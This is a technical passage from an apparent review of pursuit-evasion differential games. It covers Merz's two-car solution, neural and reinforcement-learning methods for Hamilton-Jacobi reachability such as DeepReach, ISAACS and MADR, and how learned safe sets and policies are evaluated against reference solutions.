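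The choice of origin affects how hard the tube is to compute. Merz put the pursuer at the origin, which gives the part of the tube that bulges out from the cylinder an edge too thin for Mitchell's grid solver to resolve in 2001. With the evader at the origin, the same solver reproduced the bulge well even on fairly coarse grids. Its largest error at about 60,000 points on the barrier was never much more than the width of a grid cell. Moving the origin to the evader rotates each slice by an angle that depends on the relative heading. The slices keep their shapes but stack differently, which makes the bulge thicker in the heading direction. Results for the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, although the cars and their best manoeuvres are the same.

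### Which variants still have an answer

Mitchell also lists larger versions of the game for testing methods said to work where grids do not. Merz's solution applies to some of these versions, fully or in part.

| Version | State variables | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical cars, relative coordinates | 3 | Exact, apart from numerical root-finding |
| The same cars, absolute coordinates | 6 | The same exact answer |
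| Pursuer can change heading at any instant | 2 | Bound, or a numerical solution |
| Two pursuers, one evader | 6 | Bound from the separate pairs |
| Different turning limits | 3 | Bound, some partial results, or a numerical solution |
| Speed as an additional input | 3 | Numerical only |
| Acceleration as an input | 5 or 7 | Numerical only |

The six-dimensional version uses the position and heading of each car on the plane. To look up its answer, let Δx and Δy be the pursuer's position minus the evader's, and let θₑ and θₚ be the headings. Then

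$$x_1=\Delta x\cos\theta_e+\Delta y\sin\theta_e,\quad x_2=-\Delta x\sin\theta_e+\Delta y\cos\theta_e,\quad x_3=\theta_p-\theta_e$$

Merz's solution applies to these three numbers, so a tester can check a learned value at any state without a six-dimensional grid. The value must also stay the same when both cars are moved or rotated together, which gives another check. Walls or fixed obstacles would remove this symmetry, and the exact solution would no longer apply. Because the six-dimensional value depends on only three combinations of the coordinates, a method that does well here may still fail on a game that has six independent coordinates.

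The capture condition printed for this version has the wrong indices and needs correcting before it is used in a program. If the evader's coordinates are numbered 1 to 3 and the pursuer's 4 to 6, the distance between the cars is the square root of (x₄ − x₁)² + (x₅ − x₂)². Mitchell's paper has x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂ instead, and the first of these subtracts a position from a heading. Wang and Wu make the same error.

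In the two-dimensional version, the state is only the relative position, and one player chooses the relative heading. If the evader chooses, it can always make the headings equal and escape, so the tube is the capture circle. If the pursuer chooses, Mitchell equates the tube with the projection of the three-dimensional one, which is the set of positions lost for at least one heading. This is correct if the pursuer picks a heading once, before the start. But the equation he solves lets it pick a new one at every instant, which no car can do. With β = 0.5, such a pursuer can win from 3.00 straight ahead instead of 2.93, because it doesn't need time to turn. The projection is therefore only part of the true tube.

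With two pursuers and one evader, either pursuer can ignore the other and play the two-car game alone. If V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two separate games, then

$$V(\tau,x)\le\min\{V_1(\tau,x),\,V_2(\tau,x)\}$$

The true value can be lower than the pairwise bound because the pursuers can cooperate. A pursuer ahead on the left may leave the evader a way out to the right that a second pursuer may close. Treating the bound as the solution would therefore produce false-safe errors. The bound still works as a one-sided test, since a learned value above it must be wrong, but a value below it may be right. Wang and Wu use the union of pairwise tubes as a visual check in a nine-dimensional game with three vehicles and warn that it misses three-way interactions.

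The bound reverses if one pursuer has to catch two evaders at the same moment. Each evader can guarantee the margin it would have if pursued alone, so the true value is at least the larger of the two separate values.

Merz's derivation relies on equal speeds and turning limits, so it does not apply to unequal cars. If the cars differ only in turning, the tube for identical cars still gives a bound, because being able to turn more sharply cannot hurt a player. The new tube contains the old one if the pursuer's turning limit is relaxed, and lies within it if the evader's is. Buzikov and Galyaev cite an analytical barrier for an evader with superior speed or turning, and Howells (2004), in *Game-Theoretic Approach with Cost Manipulation to Vehicular Collision Avoidance*, extends the almost analytic boundary to cars that are not identical. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion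 Game* cites a condition for capture from every starting position, which is that the pursuer must be faster and must not be much less manoeuvrable. For any particular pair of cars, the game still has three state variables, so a fine grid can supply a numerical reference.

If the drivers can also choose their speeds, three relative coordinates still describe the game, but Mitchell sees no obvious way to extend Merz's method to it. If they control acceleration instead, both speeds become state variables, for a total of five. If they also control angular acceleration, the total is seven, and a tester has neither a formula nor a numerical solution that is practical to compute.

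## How value functions and policies for these games are learned

A neural network can store a value function without a grid. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a state and a time to go and returns an estimate of V. The network that Bansal and Tomlin used for the game of two identical cars has a few hundred thousand weights. Describing the same game with six coordinates instead of three adds only about 1,500 weights, while a grid with 100 points per dimension would become a million times larger.

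Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Usually the loss compares the outputs with correct answers. For most pursuit games, the correct answers are unknown, so the training signal must come from elsewhere, such as the outcomes of simulated chases or how far the outputs are from satisfying the HJI equation.

### Training on the error in the equation

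DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, uses the equation. At a randomly chosen state and time, a program can calculate the slopes of the network's output exactly, insert them into the HJI equation and see by how much the equation fails to hold. In the notation used here, the loss at a sampled point is

$$L=\big|V_\theta(0,x)-\ell(x)\big|+\lambda\,\Big|\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla V_\theta),\ V_\theta-\ell(x)\Big\}\Big|$$

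where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term applies only to samples with no time left, where the correct value is known to be ℓ. Without it, the network could output −10 everywhere. A constant has no slopes and never exceeds ℓ, so it satisfies the equation perfectly.

For the two-car game, training began with 10,000 iterations on the first term alone. The next 100,000 iterations also included the equation error, and each used about 65,000 random states. During this phase, the range of sampled times grew steadily backward from the end of the chase, covering the last half second by the halfway point and the full one-second horizon by the end. The whole run took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

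The gradual widening matters because correct values are available only at τ = 0 and have to spread from there. In the line game, suppose a function equals ℓ at τ = 0, drops to −10 within the first hundredth of a second and then stays flat. It has the right starting values and zero equation error for the other 99% of a one-second horizon. The drop adds little error, because the larger of the two branches there is only V − ℓ. At a gap of 5 metres, the average error over the whole second is 0.07, and a faster drop would make it smaller. If all the samples come from the first hundredth of a second, however, the same function has an average error of 7.

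DeepReach also differs from most networks in using sine as its activation function, the fixed function that a network applies to each number between layers. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, so its slopes are constant within each piece and jump at the edges. This makes ReLU poorly suited to a loss built from slopes and to a steering rule that depends on their signs. The derivative of a sine wave is another sine wave, so the slopes of DeepReach's network vary smoothly. In the two-car game, the sine network was far more accurate than networks with three other activation functions.

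Sine networks can produce ripples in their output, though. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, by Zeyuan Feng and colleagues, shows them in a successor of DeepReach trained to learn the value for a drone flying through a narrow gate. Ripples harm the steering more than the value, because the steering depends on the slope of V. A ripple 1 centimetre high and 10 centimetres long changes V very little, but its slope reaches 0.63, enough to reverse the sign of a gentle true slope.

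Another weakness is that the training loss measures average equation error. As the boat example showed, a function can have a tiny average error and still classify a state as safe when failure from it is unavoidable.

### Exact end values and Hamiltonians without a formula

The balance λ takes tuning, and the first term of the loss only encourages the network to match ℓ at the end of the chase. Li and colleagues remove both problems by building the end values into the formula:

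$$V_\theta(\tau,x)=e^{-\tau}\,\ell(x)+\big(1-e^{-\tau}\big)\,N_\theta(\tau,x)$$

Here N is the network's output. Its weight is zero at τ = 0, so V equals ℓ there whatever the value of N. The weight on ℓ falls to 37% after one second and 5% after three, which keeps the kinks in ℓ from dominating the value far from the end. The formula still allows functions that are correct at τ = 0 and then drop, so gradually widening the range of sampled times can still help. Li and colleagues sampled all times at once in their pursuit games, but went back to widening the range for a drone that had to reach a target without crashing.

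Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with the Hamiltonian, which DeepReach has to evaluate at every sample. This is easy when the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and the best steering is bang-bang, meaning always at one limit or the other. They change the two-car game so that the evader slows down as it turns, from 0.75 metres per second in a straight line to 0.50 at full lock. Its steering rate then affects its speed as well as its heading, and the best rate may lie anywhere between the limits.

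Their program therefore searches for the best inputs at every sample. In each round, it changes u a little in the direction that raises ∇V · f and d a little in the direction that lowers it, then moves either input back to its limit if it has exceeded it. It repeats this until the inputs settle or it reaches its maximum of 100 to 500 rounds, then computes H and the equation error from those inputs.

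The difficulty is how to adjust the weights afterwards. Changing a weight changes the slopes of V, which change H directly and also change which inputs are best. Following the second effect means either storing every round of the search or solving an extra set of linear equations for each sample. Li and colleagues prove that the second effect is zero, so the program can treat the inputs as constants. A one-player example shows why. Let

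$$H(p)=\max_u\Big(p\,u-\tfrac12u^2\Big)$$

The input that maximizes p u − u²/2 is u = p, which gives H = p²/2 with slope p. Differentiating p u − u²/2 with respect to p while holding u fixed gives u, which also equals p. The two slopes match because a small change in u has no first-order effect at the best input. If the best input is at a limit, they match because a small change in p normally leaves it there.

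The proof requires the Isaacs condition and a single best pair of inputs. In the standard two-car game, the pursuer's part of H is −ω|p₃|. When p₃ is zero, every turning rate is equally good, so there is no single best pair, and H has a kink. A random sample rarely falls on such a point. The search can also stop before it converges. In a test with ten state variables, it converged for only 22% of samples with a fixed step size, compared with 98.9% with an adaptive one, yet the final training losses differed by only 3%.

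In larger games, random samples may contain too few safe states. Li and colleagues combine up to 25 of their energy-limited chases into one game, which the evaders lose if any one of them loses its chase. If 90% of states were safe in each chase, only 7% would be safe in all 25. Li and colleagues therefore sample the rarer states more often.

### Reinforcement learning and the discount

Reinforcement learning replaces the equation with the step-by-step recursion and needs only recorded steps from a simulator. For each step from a state x to the next state x′, the program uses the current network to compute the right-hand side of the recursion, then moves V(x) part of the way towards it. This method doesn't require writing down the equations of motion or differentiating V with respect to the state.

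On a grid, starting the recursion for an endless game from ℓ is enough to avoid its false solutions. A network starts from random weights and updates whichever states come up in the simulation, which doesn't guarantee that it avoids them.

Discounting removes the false solutions. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, proposed a recursion for a single player that, with a pursuer added, becomes

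$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_d V(x')\Big\}$$

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most 10. The margin ℓ is the same for both, taking maxima and minima cannot increase the difference, and γ then shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, the guesses differ by at most 9 after one update of every state, 8.1 after two, and so on. All starting guesses therefore approach the same solution. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and Akametalu and colleagues had proved this property for an earlier discounted recursion with two players.

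The drawback is an error in the value. The following table shows the solution for the line game with the slower evader, unlimited time and one-second steps.

| Gap (m) | Present margin | True value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.44 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 | −0.85 |

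Each row is calculated from the one above. At a gap of 5 and γ = 0.9, the value is 0.31, the sum of a tenth of the present margin (0.4) and nine tenths of the value at a gap of 4 (−0.09). An evader that will be caught appears safe because each step gives some weight to a margin that is still large.

These errors are always overestimates, because the discounted recursion mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the true value. An exact solution of the recursion can therefore make false-safe errors but not false-unsafe ones. Discounting changes nothing where the present margin is already the smallest of the whole chase, as with a faster evader.

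Moving γ closer to 1 helps, but slowly. In this game, the discounted value at a gap of n metres is n − (1 + γ + … + γⁿ), which first turns positive at 5 metres for γ = 0.9, at 14 for 0.99 and at 45 for 0.999. Over the same three values of γ, the number of full updates needed to guarantee that the starting error shrinks a hundredfold rises from 44 to 459 to 4,603. Because a contraction converges from any starting guess, a program can begin with a low γ and use the result as the starting guess for a higher one.

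The discount factor also applies per step, not per second. If the program acts every tenth of a second and keeps γ = 0.9, the value at a gap of 5 metres rises to 3.1, not far below the current margin of 4.

A γ close to 1 also magnifies the errors left after training. If one more update of every state would change V by at most 0.01 metres, V can still differ from the solution by up to 0.01/(1 − γ) metres, a standard result that Akametalu and colleagues quote. For γ = 0.99, that is 1 metre.

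The recursion of Akametalu and colleagues discounts future margins towards a cap L, the largest margin that the program allows, so the discounted value depends on the cap. At a gap of 5 metres with γ = 0.9, it is 1.05 for a cap of 4 and 3.44 for a cap of 10. The discounted value is never below the true value, so a losing state can appear safe. They show how to compensate for this if the margin always reaches its minimum within a known number of steps k. No losing state then has a discounted value above L(1 − γᵏ), so using this threshold instead of zero rejects every losing state, along with some safe ones. With L = 10, γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the threshold is 0.49.

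Ganai and colleagues describe the 2019 recursion as the faster of the two to converge, and note that the two become identical if ℓ is replaced by a yes-or-no signal for failure. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) connects this kind of learning to differential equations. It proves that as the time steps shrink, the solutions of a discounted update converge to the viscosity solution of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the usual name for the one-player form.

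### Training the controller and its opponent together

The recursion takes a maximum over the evader's actions and a minimum over the pursuer's. If each player has only a few actions, a program can compare every pair. A steering rate can take infinitely many values, so actor-critic methods train separate policy networks, called actors, to select the actions. A value network, called the critic, evaluates those actions.

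ISAACS has an actor for the controller, an actor for the adversary, and a critic. The two actors play against each other in simulation, and the critic learns the value from the recorded steps. Training then adjusts the controller's weights to favour actions to which the critic assigns higher values, and the adversary's to favour actions with lower values. Both actors choose their actions partly at random during training so that they keep trying alternatives. Teoh and colleagues say that ISAACS optimises the adversary against a given controller, which favours caution in the controller.

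All three networks change during training, so none of them has a fixed target. This can prevent learning even when the payoff is known exactly. Let the payoff be u times d, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each player can guarantee zero by choosing zero, and neither can guarantee anything better. Start at u = 0.1 and d = 0, and at every step let each player move its input by a tenth of the payoff's slope in that input, the evader upwards and the pursuer downwards:

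$$u\leftarrow u+0.1\,d,\qquad d\leftarrow d-0.1\,u$$

with both updates using the old values. The pair circles the solution instead of approaching it, and its distance from zero grows by about half a percent per step. Within 500 steps, one of the inputs reaches its limit.

Something similar can happen in a chase. If the evader usually dodges left, the pursuer learns to cut it off on the left, which makes dodging right the better choice. By the time the evader has switched, the critic's training data no longer reflect how the two play.

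The critic also estimates how the current two policies perform against each other, which may be far from the value of the game. Suppose the pursuer in the line game has learned to run at only 1 metre per second. An evader that runs away at 2 metres per second keeps its starting margin, so a perfectly accurate critic for this pair gives a value of 4 at a gap of 5 metres, although the true value for a long chase is −1. A weak pursuer makes losing states look safe for the evader, while a weak evader makes safe states look losing.

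Feng and colleagues name two further problems with this approach. The critic's errors feed into its later targets and build up over long chases, because nothing ties its values firmly to the known values at the end of the chase. The actors also get a weak signal, because the payoff depends on a single instant and most actions in a recorded chase therefore have no visible effect on it.

### Planned chases as extra training data

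MADR keeps the DeepReach loss and adds estimates of V from simulated chases. Planning for both sides at once would be hard, so Teoh and colleagues plan for one side and take the other side's actions from the gradient of the current value network.

To plan for the evader, the program draws a random state and time and generates 100 random sequences of inputs. It simulates each sequence in steps of 0.02 seconds, while the pursuer always takes the action that lowers the current network's value fastest. The score of a sequence is the smallest margin during the simulation. If the simulation stops before the chase would end, the score is the smaller of that margin and the network's value at the last state. The program then draws new sequences around the best one so far, and after ten rounds the best score becomes the training label for the starting state. For a second dataset, the program plans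 for the pursuer while the evader follows the network, and the lowest score becomes the label.

The two datasets have opposite errors. If the search is thorough and the simulation runs to the end of the chase, the evader's label cannot be below the true value, because the network's pursuer is at best perfect, and the pursuer's label cannot be above it, because the network's evader is at best perfect. In the line game, with a gap of 5 metres and four seconds left, the true value is 0. If the network's slopes were so poor that its pursuer and evader both stood still, the evader's label would be 4 and the pursuer's −1. As the slopes improve, the labels move towards each other.

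An incomplete search pushes each label in the other direction. The labels also partly depend on the network, because the simulations last only 0.2 seconds, and in a three-second game most of them end with a value that the network supplies. Teoh and colleagues also wait to collect the first data until training on the equation has produced usable slopes. For the two TurtleBots, the dataset had 20,000 entries and training took 3.6 hours in total, compared with 1.5 hours for DeepReach alone.

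Unlike ISAACS, this method has no separate actors, since both players' actions come from the same value network. This avoids training three networks together, but it gives the pursuer poor guidance in states that are clearly safe for the evader. Where V equals ℓ, the pursuer's steering may not change V. Teoh and colleagues therefore train a second value function for a pursuer that minimizes the largest distance during the chase. When the first value function assigns nearly the same value to all of the pursuer's actions, the pursuer follows the second and stays close until an opportunity comes up.

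### Working backwards in time windows

Feng and colleagues' method uses the undiscounted recursion over a limited time to go, τ. Because V is known at τ = 0 and computed backwards from there, the recursion has only one solution even without a discount. The method divides the horizon into windows and trains separate value and policy networks for each. It trains the window nearest the end of the chase first, then freezes those networks and uses their values as the starting point for the window before. In one driving task, replacing the windows with a single network cut the success rate from 99.7% to 9.3%.

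Within a window, the program first finds good actions for sampled states. For each input, it simulates one step with that input at its upper limit and the others at a middle value, then looks up the value of the resulting state. It repeats this with the lower limit. The evader uses the limit that leads to the higher value, and the pursuer uses the one that leads to the lower value. In the line game, with a gap of 5 metres and steps of a tenth of a second, running away at full speed from a stationary pursuer widens the gap to 5.2 metres, and running towards it narrows the gap to 4.8, so the evader should run away. A game between two TurtleBots needs four such lookups per state.

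The policy networks learn to imitate these actions, with less weight on states where both limits lead to nearly the same value. Both policies copy actions derived from one value network, so neither has to adapt to the other's latest changes as it would in ISAACS.

The value network is then trained on targets of two kinds, in equal parts. One-step targets come from applying the recursion once with the teacher's actions. Multi-step targets come from running the learned policies for several steps and taking the smaller of the lowest margin along the way and the network's value at the end. The one-step targets keep the value close to best play, and the multi-step targets keep it consistent with what the policies do. Before freezing a window, the program runs the learned policies from many states to the window's edge and corrects the value against the results. This correction gives more weight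 to states that the network classifies as safe but from which the policies lose.

Comparing next states uses differences in V instead of its slope, so the network doesn't need to be smooth. But these differences can be very small. If V changes by 0.1 metres per radian of a TurtleBot's heading, full left and full right steering lead to values only 8 millimetres apart after 0.02 seconds, and a small local error in the network can reverse the choice. Longer steps make the difference larger but describe the motion less accurately. Feng and colleagues got the best results in their driving task with steps of 0.1 to 0.15 seconds.

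The method also considers only the extremes of each input, although with steps of finite length the best action may lie in between. Feng and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a narrow ridge, which falls off if it steers fully to either side. They prove for one player that rapid switching between extremes can imitate any intermediate input as the steps shrink to zero. They also offer a variant that tests the middle value as a third candidate. This would suit the pursuer in Merz's game, which has to drive straight for much of the head-on chase.

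### What each method needs

| Method | Equations of motion | Simulated motion | Slopes of V in the state | How inputs may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | Required | Not required | Required | Any way that gives a formula for H |
| Li and colleagues | Required | Not required | Required | Nonlinearly, if the search can find the best pair |
| Discounted recursion | Not required | Recorded steps | Not required | Any way |
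| ISAACS | Not required | Runs with both players | Not required | Any way |
| MADR | Required | Planned runs | Required | Linearly |
| Feng and colleagues | Not required | Steps from any chosen state | Not required | Linearly |

Li and colleagues call their method gradient-free, as do Feng and colleagues, but they mean different things. Li's method passes no gradient through the search for the best inputs but still needs the gradient of V, which Feng's method does not use.

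When the state has no convenient equations, a simulator is enough for learning. Feng and colleagues trained a model racing car using a few measurements and overhead images of 128 by 128 pixels, more than 16,000 inputs in total. Nobody has a formula for how each pixel changes when the car steers. Their method requires a simulator that can start from any state, and they expect it to work poorly for tasks with many contacts, such as handling objects, where most randomly chosen states are useless. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids that problem by collecting states through play, but it trains poorly on states it rarely visits.

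A car that slows down as it turns violates the requirement of linear inputs, and a method that tries only full left and full right would miss the intermediate steering that may be best. A game whose state moves at the rate u times d also violates the requirement. With the pursuer's input held at its middle value of zero, the evader's two limits lead to the same next state, so comparing them doesn't show which is better.

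All of these methods can learn the standard game with two TurtleBots because it meets every requirement in the table. Its equations are short, the steering input enters them linearly, and a program can simulate the game from any state.

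## Comparing a learned solution with the true one

A tester who knows the true value of a game can ask whether a learned solution has the right values, whether it sorts states correctly into safe and lost, and whether its policy survives a strong opponent. A solution can do well on one of these and badly on another. Let V̂ be the learned value and π the evader's learned policy. The true value V is the standard for the values and for the sorting. Judging the policy takes another function, the margin that π guarantees whatever the pursuer does:

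$$V_\pi(\tau,x)=\inf_{d(\cdot)}\ \min_{0\le s\le\tau}\ \ell(x(s)),\qquad u=\pi(x)$$

When the game has a value, V_π is never above V, because no policy can guarantee more than best play does.

| Question | What to compare | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value right? | V̂ with V | Average or largest error |
| Is the safe set right? | The sign of V̂ with the sign of V | False-safe and false-unsafe errors, volume, overlap |
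| Does the policy survive? | The sign of V_π in states where V is positive | Share of truly safe starts from which the evader escapes |

Suppose V̂ is 0.3 metres too high everywhere. Its slopes are all correct, so the steering is correct too, but it misclassifies every state with a true value between −0.3 and 0 as safe. The false function W for the line game classifies every state correctly but gets many values wrong. A small ripple in V̂ can reverse the steering while barely changing the values or the set of states classified as safe.

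In small games, learned values can come very close to the true ones. Wang and Wu report a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ for a sine network on the game of two identical cars. That corresponds to a typical error of about a centimetre, compared with a capture radius of 25 centimetres. But the average covers the whole region, including states far from the boundary, where even a much larger error would not change the predicted winner.

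For the two-dimensional game with limited energy, Li and colleagues found that the volume of their learned tube differed from that of a grid solution by 0.11%. However, a tube in the wrong place can have the right volume. Intersection over union avoids this problem by dividing the volume two sets share by the total volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that don't overlap.

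### A high overlap for a nearly empty set

Teoh and colleagues computed the overlap for the game between two TurtleBots, using a grid solution as the reference. They measured volumes in a region that extends 1.5 metres in each direction along x and y. The first two columns below are their figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Solution | States called lost | Published overlap | Overlap of the lost sets | Lost states called safe |
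|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 1.000 | 1 | None |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 | 0.96 | Almost none |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 | 0.61 | 39% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 | 0.05 | 95% |

ISAACS finds about a twentieth of the lost states but scores 0.928. The two lost sets share at most 0.37% of the region and together cover at least 7.51%, so the ratio of their intersection to their union is at most 0.37/7.51, or about 0.05. The score of 0.928 therefore can't be the overlap of the lost sets.

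The published figure is instead consistent with the overlap of the safe sets. The safe set covers 92.49% of the region in the grid solution and 99.63% in ISAACS. If the smaller set lies inside the larger one, their overlap is 92.49/99.63 = 0.928. The same calculation gives 92.49/95.40 = 0.969 for DeepReach and 92.18/92.49 = 0.997 for MADR, so all three results match the published scores.

A program that classified every state as safe would score 0.925 on this measure, almost as high as ISAACS. The score also depends on the region. If the region were doubled by adding only safe states, the ISAACS score would rise to 0.964 with no change in the learned function, while the overlap of the lost sets would stay at 0.05.

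MADR's errors are nearly all false-unsafe, because its lost set contains practically all of the true lost set plus a little more. DeepReach and ISAACS make mostly false-safe errors. Teoh and colleagues report that MADR is within 0.03% of the grid solution, but the two volumes in their table differ by 0.31 percentage points.

### What an error rate divides by

Error rates can mislead in a similar way. Feng and colleagues tested their method on a task with no opponent, in which one controller steers two oncoming cars past a stranded vehicle within eight seconds. They started the cars at opposite ends of the road, at low speed and facing their goals, so that every start was safe by construction. The learned controller failed in 286 of 100,000 runs (0.29%), but the paper reports a false-safe rate of 100%.

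This is because the paper divides the failures among starts called safe by all failures, including those among starts called lost. The learned value correctly called every start safe, so all 286 failures were among starts called safe and the rate was 100%. A reinforcement-learning method had almost the same rate, 99.97%, although it succeeded in only 3.5% of its runs. A successor of DeepReach had a perfect rate of zero because it called every start lost, but it succeeded in only 2.5% of its runs.

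In the 286 failures, the starts were safe and the value correctly classified them as safe, but the policy failed to keep the cars safe. The failures are therefore not false-safe errors by the definition used here. Feng and colleagues give the same explanation. A table that reported the accuracy of the set separately from the success of the policy would have made this clear.

Adding both kinds of error together also hides how dangerous the errors are. For a nine-dimensional game with three vehicles, Wang and Wu simulated 100,000 starts for each of several networks, with each network steering all the vehicles. They counted a violation whenever a start classified as safe ended in a collision or a start classified as lost did not. The violation rates ranged from 18% to 28%. For a vehicle that has to avoid collisions, the network with the highest rate made less dangerous errors than another network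 with a rate of 19%. With the first network, every start that ended in a collision had a learned value of −0.085 or less, so none had been classified as safe. With the second, one collision began in a state with a learned value of 0.44, well above the capture radius of 0.25.

### Every evader against every pursuer

A controller can steer badly even when its safe set is correct, so Teoh and colleagues also tested the policies directly. They played every evader against every pursuer from each of 100 starting states with a grid value between 0 and 0.1 metres. The table gives the number of captures. "MADR with following" is the pursuer that uses a second value function to stay close when it cannot yet attack.

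| Evader | Grid pursuer | MADR with following | MADR pursuer | DeepReach pursuer | ISAACS pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| MADR | 17 | 13 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepReach | 71 | 70 | 58 | 45 | 63 |
| ISAACS | 60 | 56 | 55 | 20 | 32 |

A perfect evader would have a row of zeros. The largest number in each row comes closest to the worst case, and the grid pursuer produces it in every row, alone or tied with MADR's pursuer. The choice of opponent matters a great deal, as the range in the ISAACS row shows. Averaging a row would make the result depend on which pursuers the experimenters included, since each added weak pursuer would lower the average.

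The largest entry in an evader's row can still be lower than the number of starts from which it loses to at least one of the five pursuers, because different pursuers may win from different starts. The true number lies between the largest entry and the sum of the row, which for MADR means between 17 and 55. Publishing the outcome for each start, rather than only the totals, would give the exact number.

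DeepReach found far more of the lost states than ISAACS did, but its evader did worse against every pursuer, so accuracy in finding lost states did not predict which evader would do better. This may be because ISAACS trains a separate policy network for the evader, whereas DeepReach steers by the gradient of its value function.

The ISAACS evader did much better against its own training partner than against the grid pursuer, which is consistent with a known weakness of joint training. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots to withstand attacks, an adversary trained alongside a controller may stop improving, and the controller then overfits to a weak opponent.

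The table is less informative about the pursuers. Every start is supposed to be safe for the evader, so the columns only measure how well each pursuer exploits mistakes. Measuring how often a pursuer forces the captures it should would require starts with negative values, from which a perfect pursuer always wins.

Even the ranking of the pursuers depends on the evader. The following rule raised MADR's captures of the DeepReach evader from 58 to 70 but lowered its captures of the grid evader from 10 to 6. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a larger reversal with simulated drones. A learned pursuer was better than hand-written rules at catching the agile evader it had trained with, but in a larger arena it caught simpler evaders much less often than the rules did.

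### Errors in the reference solution

The grid evader's 10 losses to the grid pursuer have several possible causes. Some starts labelled safe may have been losing positions, or the evader may have steered wrongly because it estimated slopes from neighbouring grid points. The evader can also lose a few centimetres because the game is played in finite time steps.

Errors of this size are not surprising in six dimensions. A grid with 40 points in each of six coordinates has about 4 billion cells and needs 33 gigabytes at eight bytes per cell. Neighbouring points along the six-metre side of the floor would be about 15 centimetres apart, more than the 10-centimetre range of values from which Teoh and colleagues drew their starts. Interpolation errors can be smaller than the grid spacing, but not reliably near a crease.

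This makes small differences in the table hard to interpret. MADR's evader lost from 17 of the 100 starts and the grid evader from 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the same mislabelled starts may also account for losses by both evaders. The other two evaders lost from 60 and 71 starts, far too many for chance or mislabelling to explain.

For starting positions where the edges of the floor have no effect, Merz's solution could show whether the evader could have avoided capture. An evader caught after starting outside his barrier made a steering mistake, but if it started inside, the pursuer could force the capture, provided three seconds is long enough.

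A grid solution can look worse than a learned one in a test of this kind. Feng and colleagues set up a four-dimensional game in which a car has to avoid a person. The car can drive at 0.1 to 1 metre per second and turn at up to 1 radian per second. The researchers modelled the person as a vehicle with a fixed speed of 1 metre per second that can turn twice as fast as the car. A collision means coming within half a metre. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each solution.

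| Solution | Called safe, ended in collision | Called lost, no collision |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | 1,569 | 10 |
| Learned | 206 | 35 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the grid solver's 1,569 errors to numerical artefacts. The players' different strengths make the value change sharply between neighbouring states, and a grid handles such changes poorly. Their pictures of the grid solution show irregularities that fit this explanation.

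The counts don't show that the learned value is closer to the truth. Feng and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of whether a value is consistent with the policies derived from it. Each solution steered both its own pursuer and its own evader, so the two evaders faced different opponents. A collision under the grid solution might mean that its value was wrong, that its value was right but its evader steered badly, or that its pursuer was good at exposing mistakes. Playing each evader against the other solution's pursuer would help separate these possibilities. Repeating the grid calculation with half the spacing would also help, because errors caused by the grid should shrink.

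### Larger games and longer chases

Few larger games have any reference solution. Teoh and colleagues also tested a one-second chase between two drones with ten state variables each. The evader loses if it enters a half-ellipsoid zone below the pursuer, where rotor downwash would disturb it. From 100 random starts, MADR's evader lost 0 to 7 times, depending on the pursuer. The DeepReach evader lost 8 to 11 times, and an evader that planned by simulating random manoeuvres lost 21 to 29 times.

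The evaders ranked in the same order against every pursuer, but the gaps between them are hard to judge. Nobody knows how many of the 100 starts were lost for the evader from the beginning. Against MADR's strongest pursuer, MADR's evader lost 7 times and the DeepReach evader 9 times, which is no real difference. Against the planning pursuer, they lost 1 and 11 times respectively. If both evaders faced the same starts, MADR's evader escaped from at least 10 of the 11 starts where the DeepReach evader lost. Those losses need not have been mistakes under best play, since a better pursuer might have beaten either evader from the same starts.

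The ten-dimensional game of Feng and colleagues, with two pursuers and one evader, has the same problem. Both the learned evader and the learned pursuers did better than versions that used a standard planner. The learned pursuers caught the planning evader in 88% of 50 trials, while the planning pursuers caught the same evader in 36%. But the planners were weak opponents for a game about cooperation, because each planning pursuer minimised its own distance to the evader without regard to the other. Without a reference, the 42% capture rate between the learned players is hard to interpret. The sample is also small. The planning pursuers never caught the learned evader, but with 50 trials that result is compatible with a true capture rate of up to about 6%.

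Teoh and colleagues ran chases of up to 500 seconds on real TurtleBots, although the policies came from values computed for a three-second horizon. They averaged capture times over six starts with the robots far apart. Against the grid pursuer, the grid evader lasted 31 seconds and MADR's evader lasted 15. Against the grid evader, MADR's pursuer needed 84 seconds, or 37 with the following rule, and the DeepReach pursuer needed 355. Teoh and colleagues describe MADR's results as comparable to the grid's, but the differences are substantial, at a factor of two for the evader and nearly three for the pursuer without the following rule, though six starts leave them uncertain.

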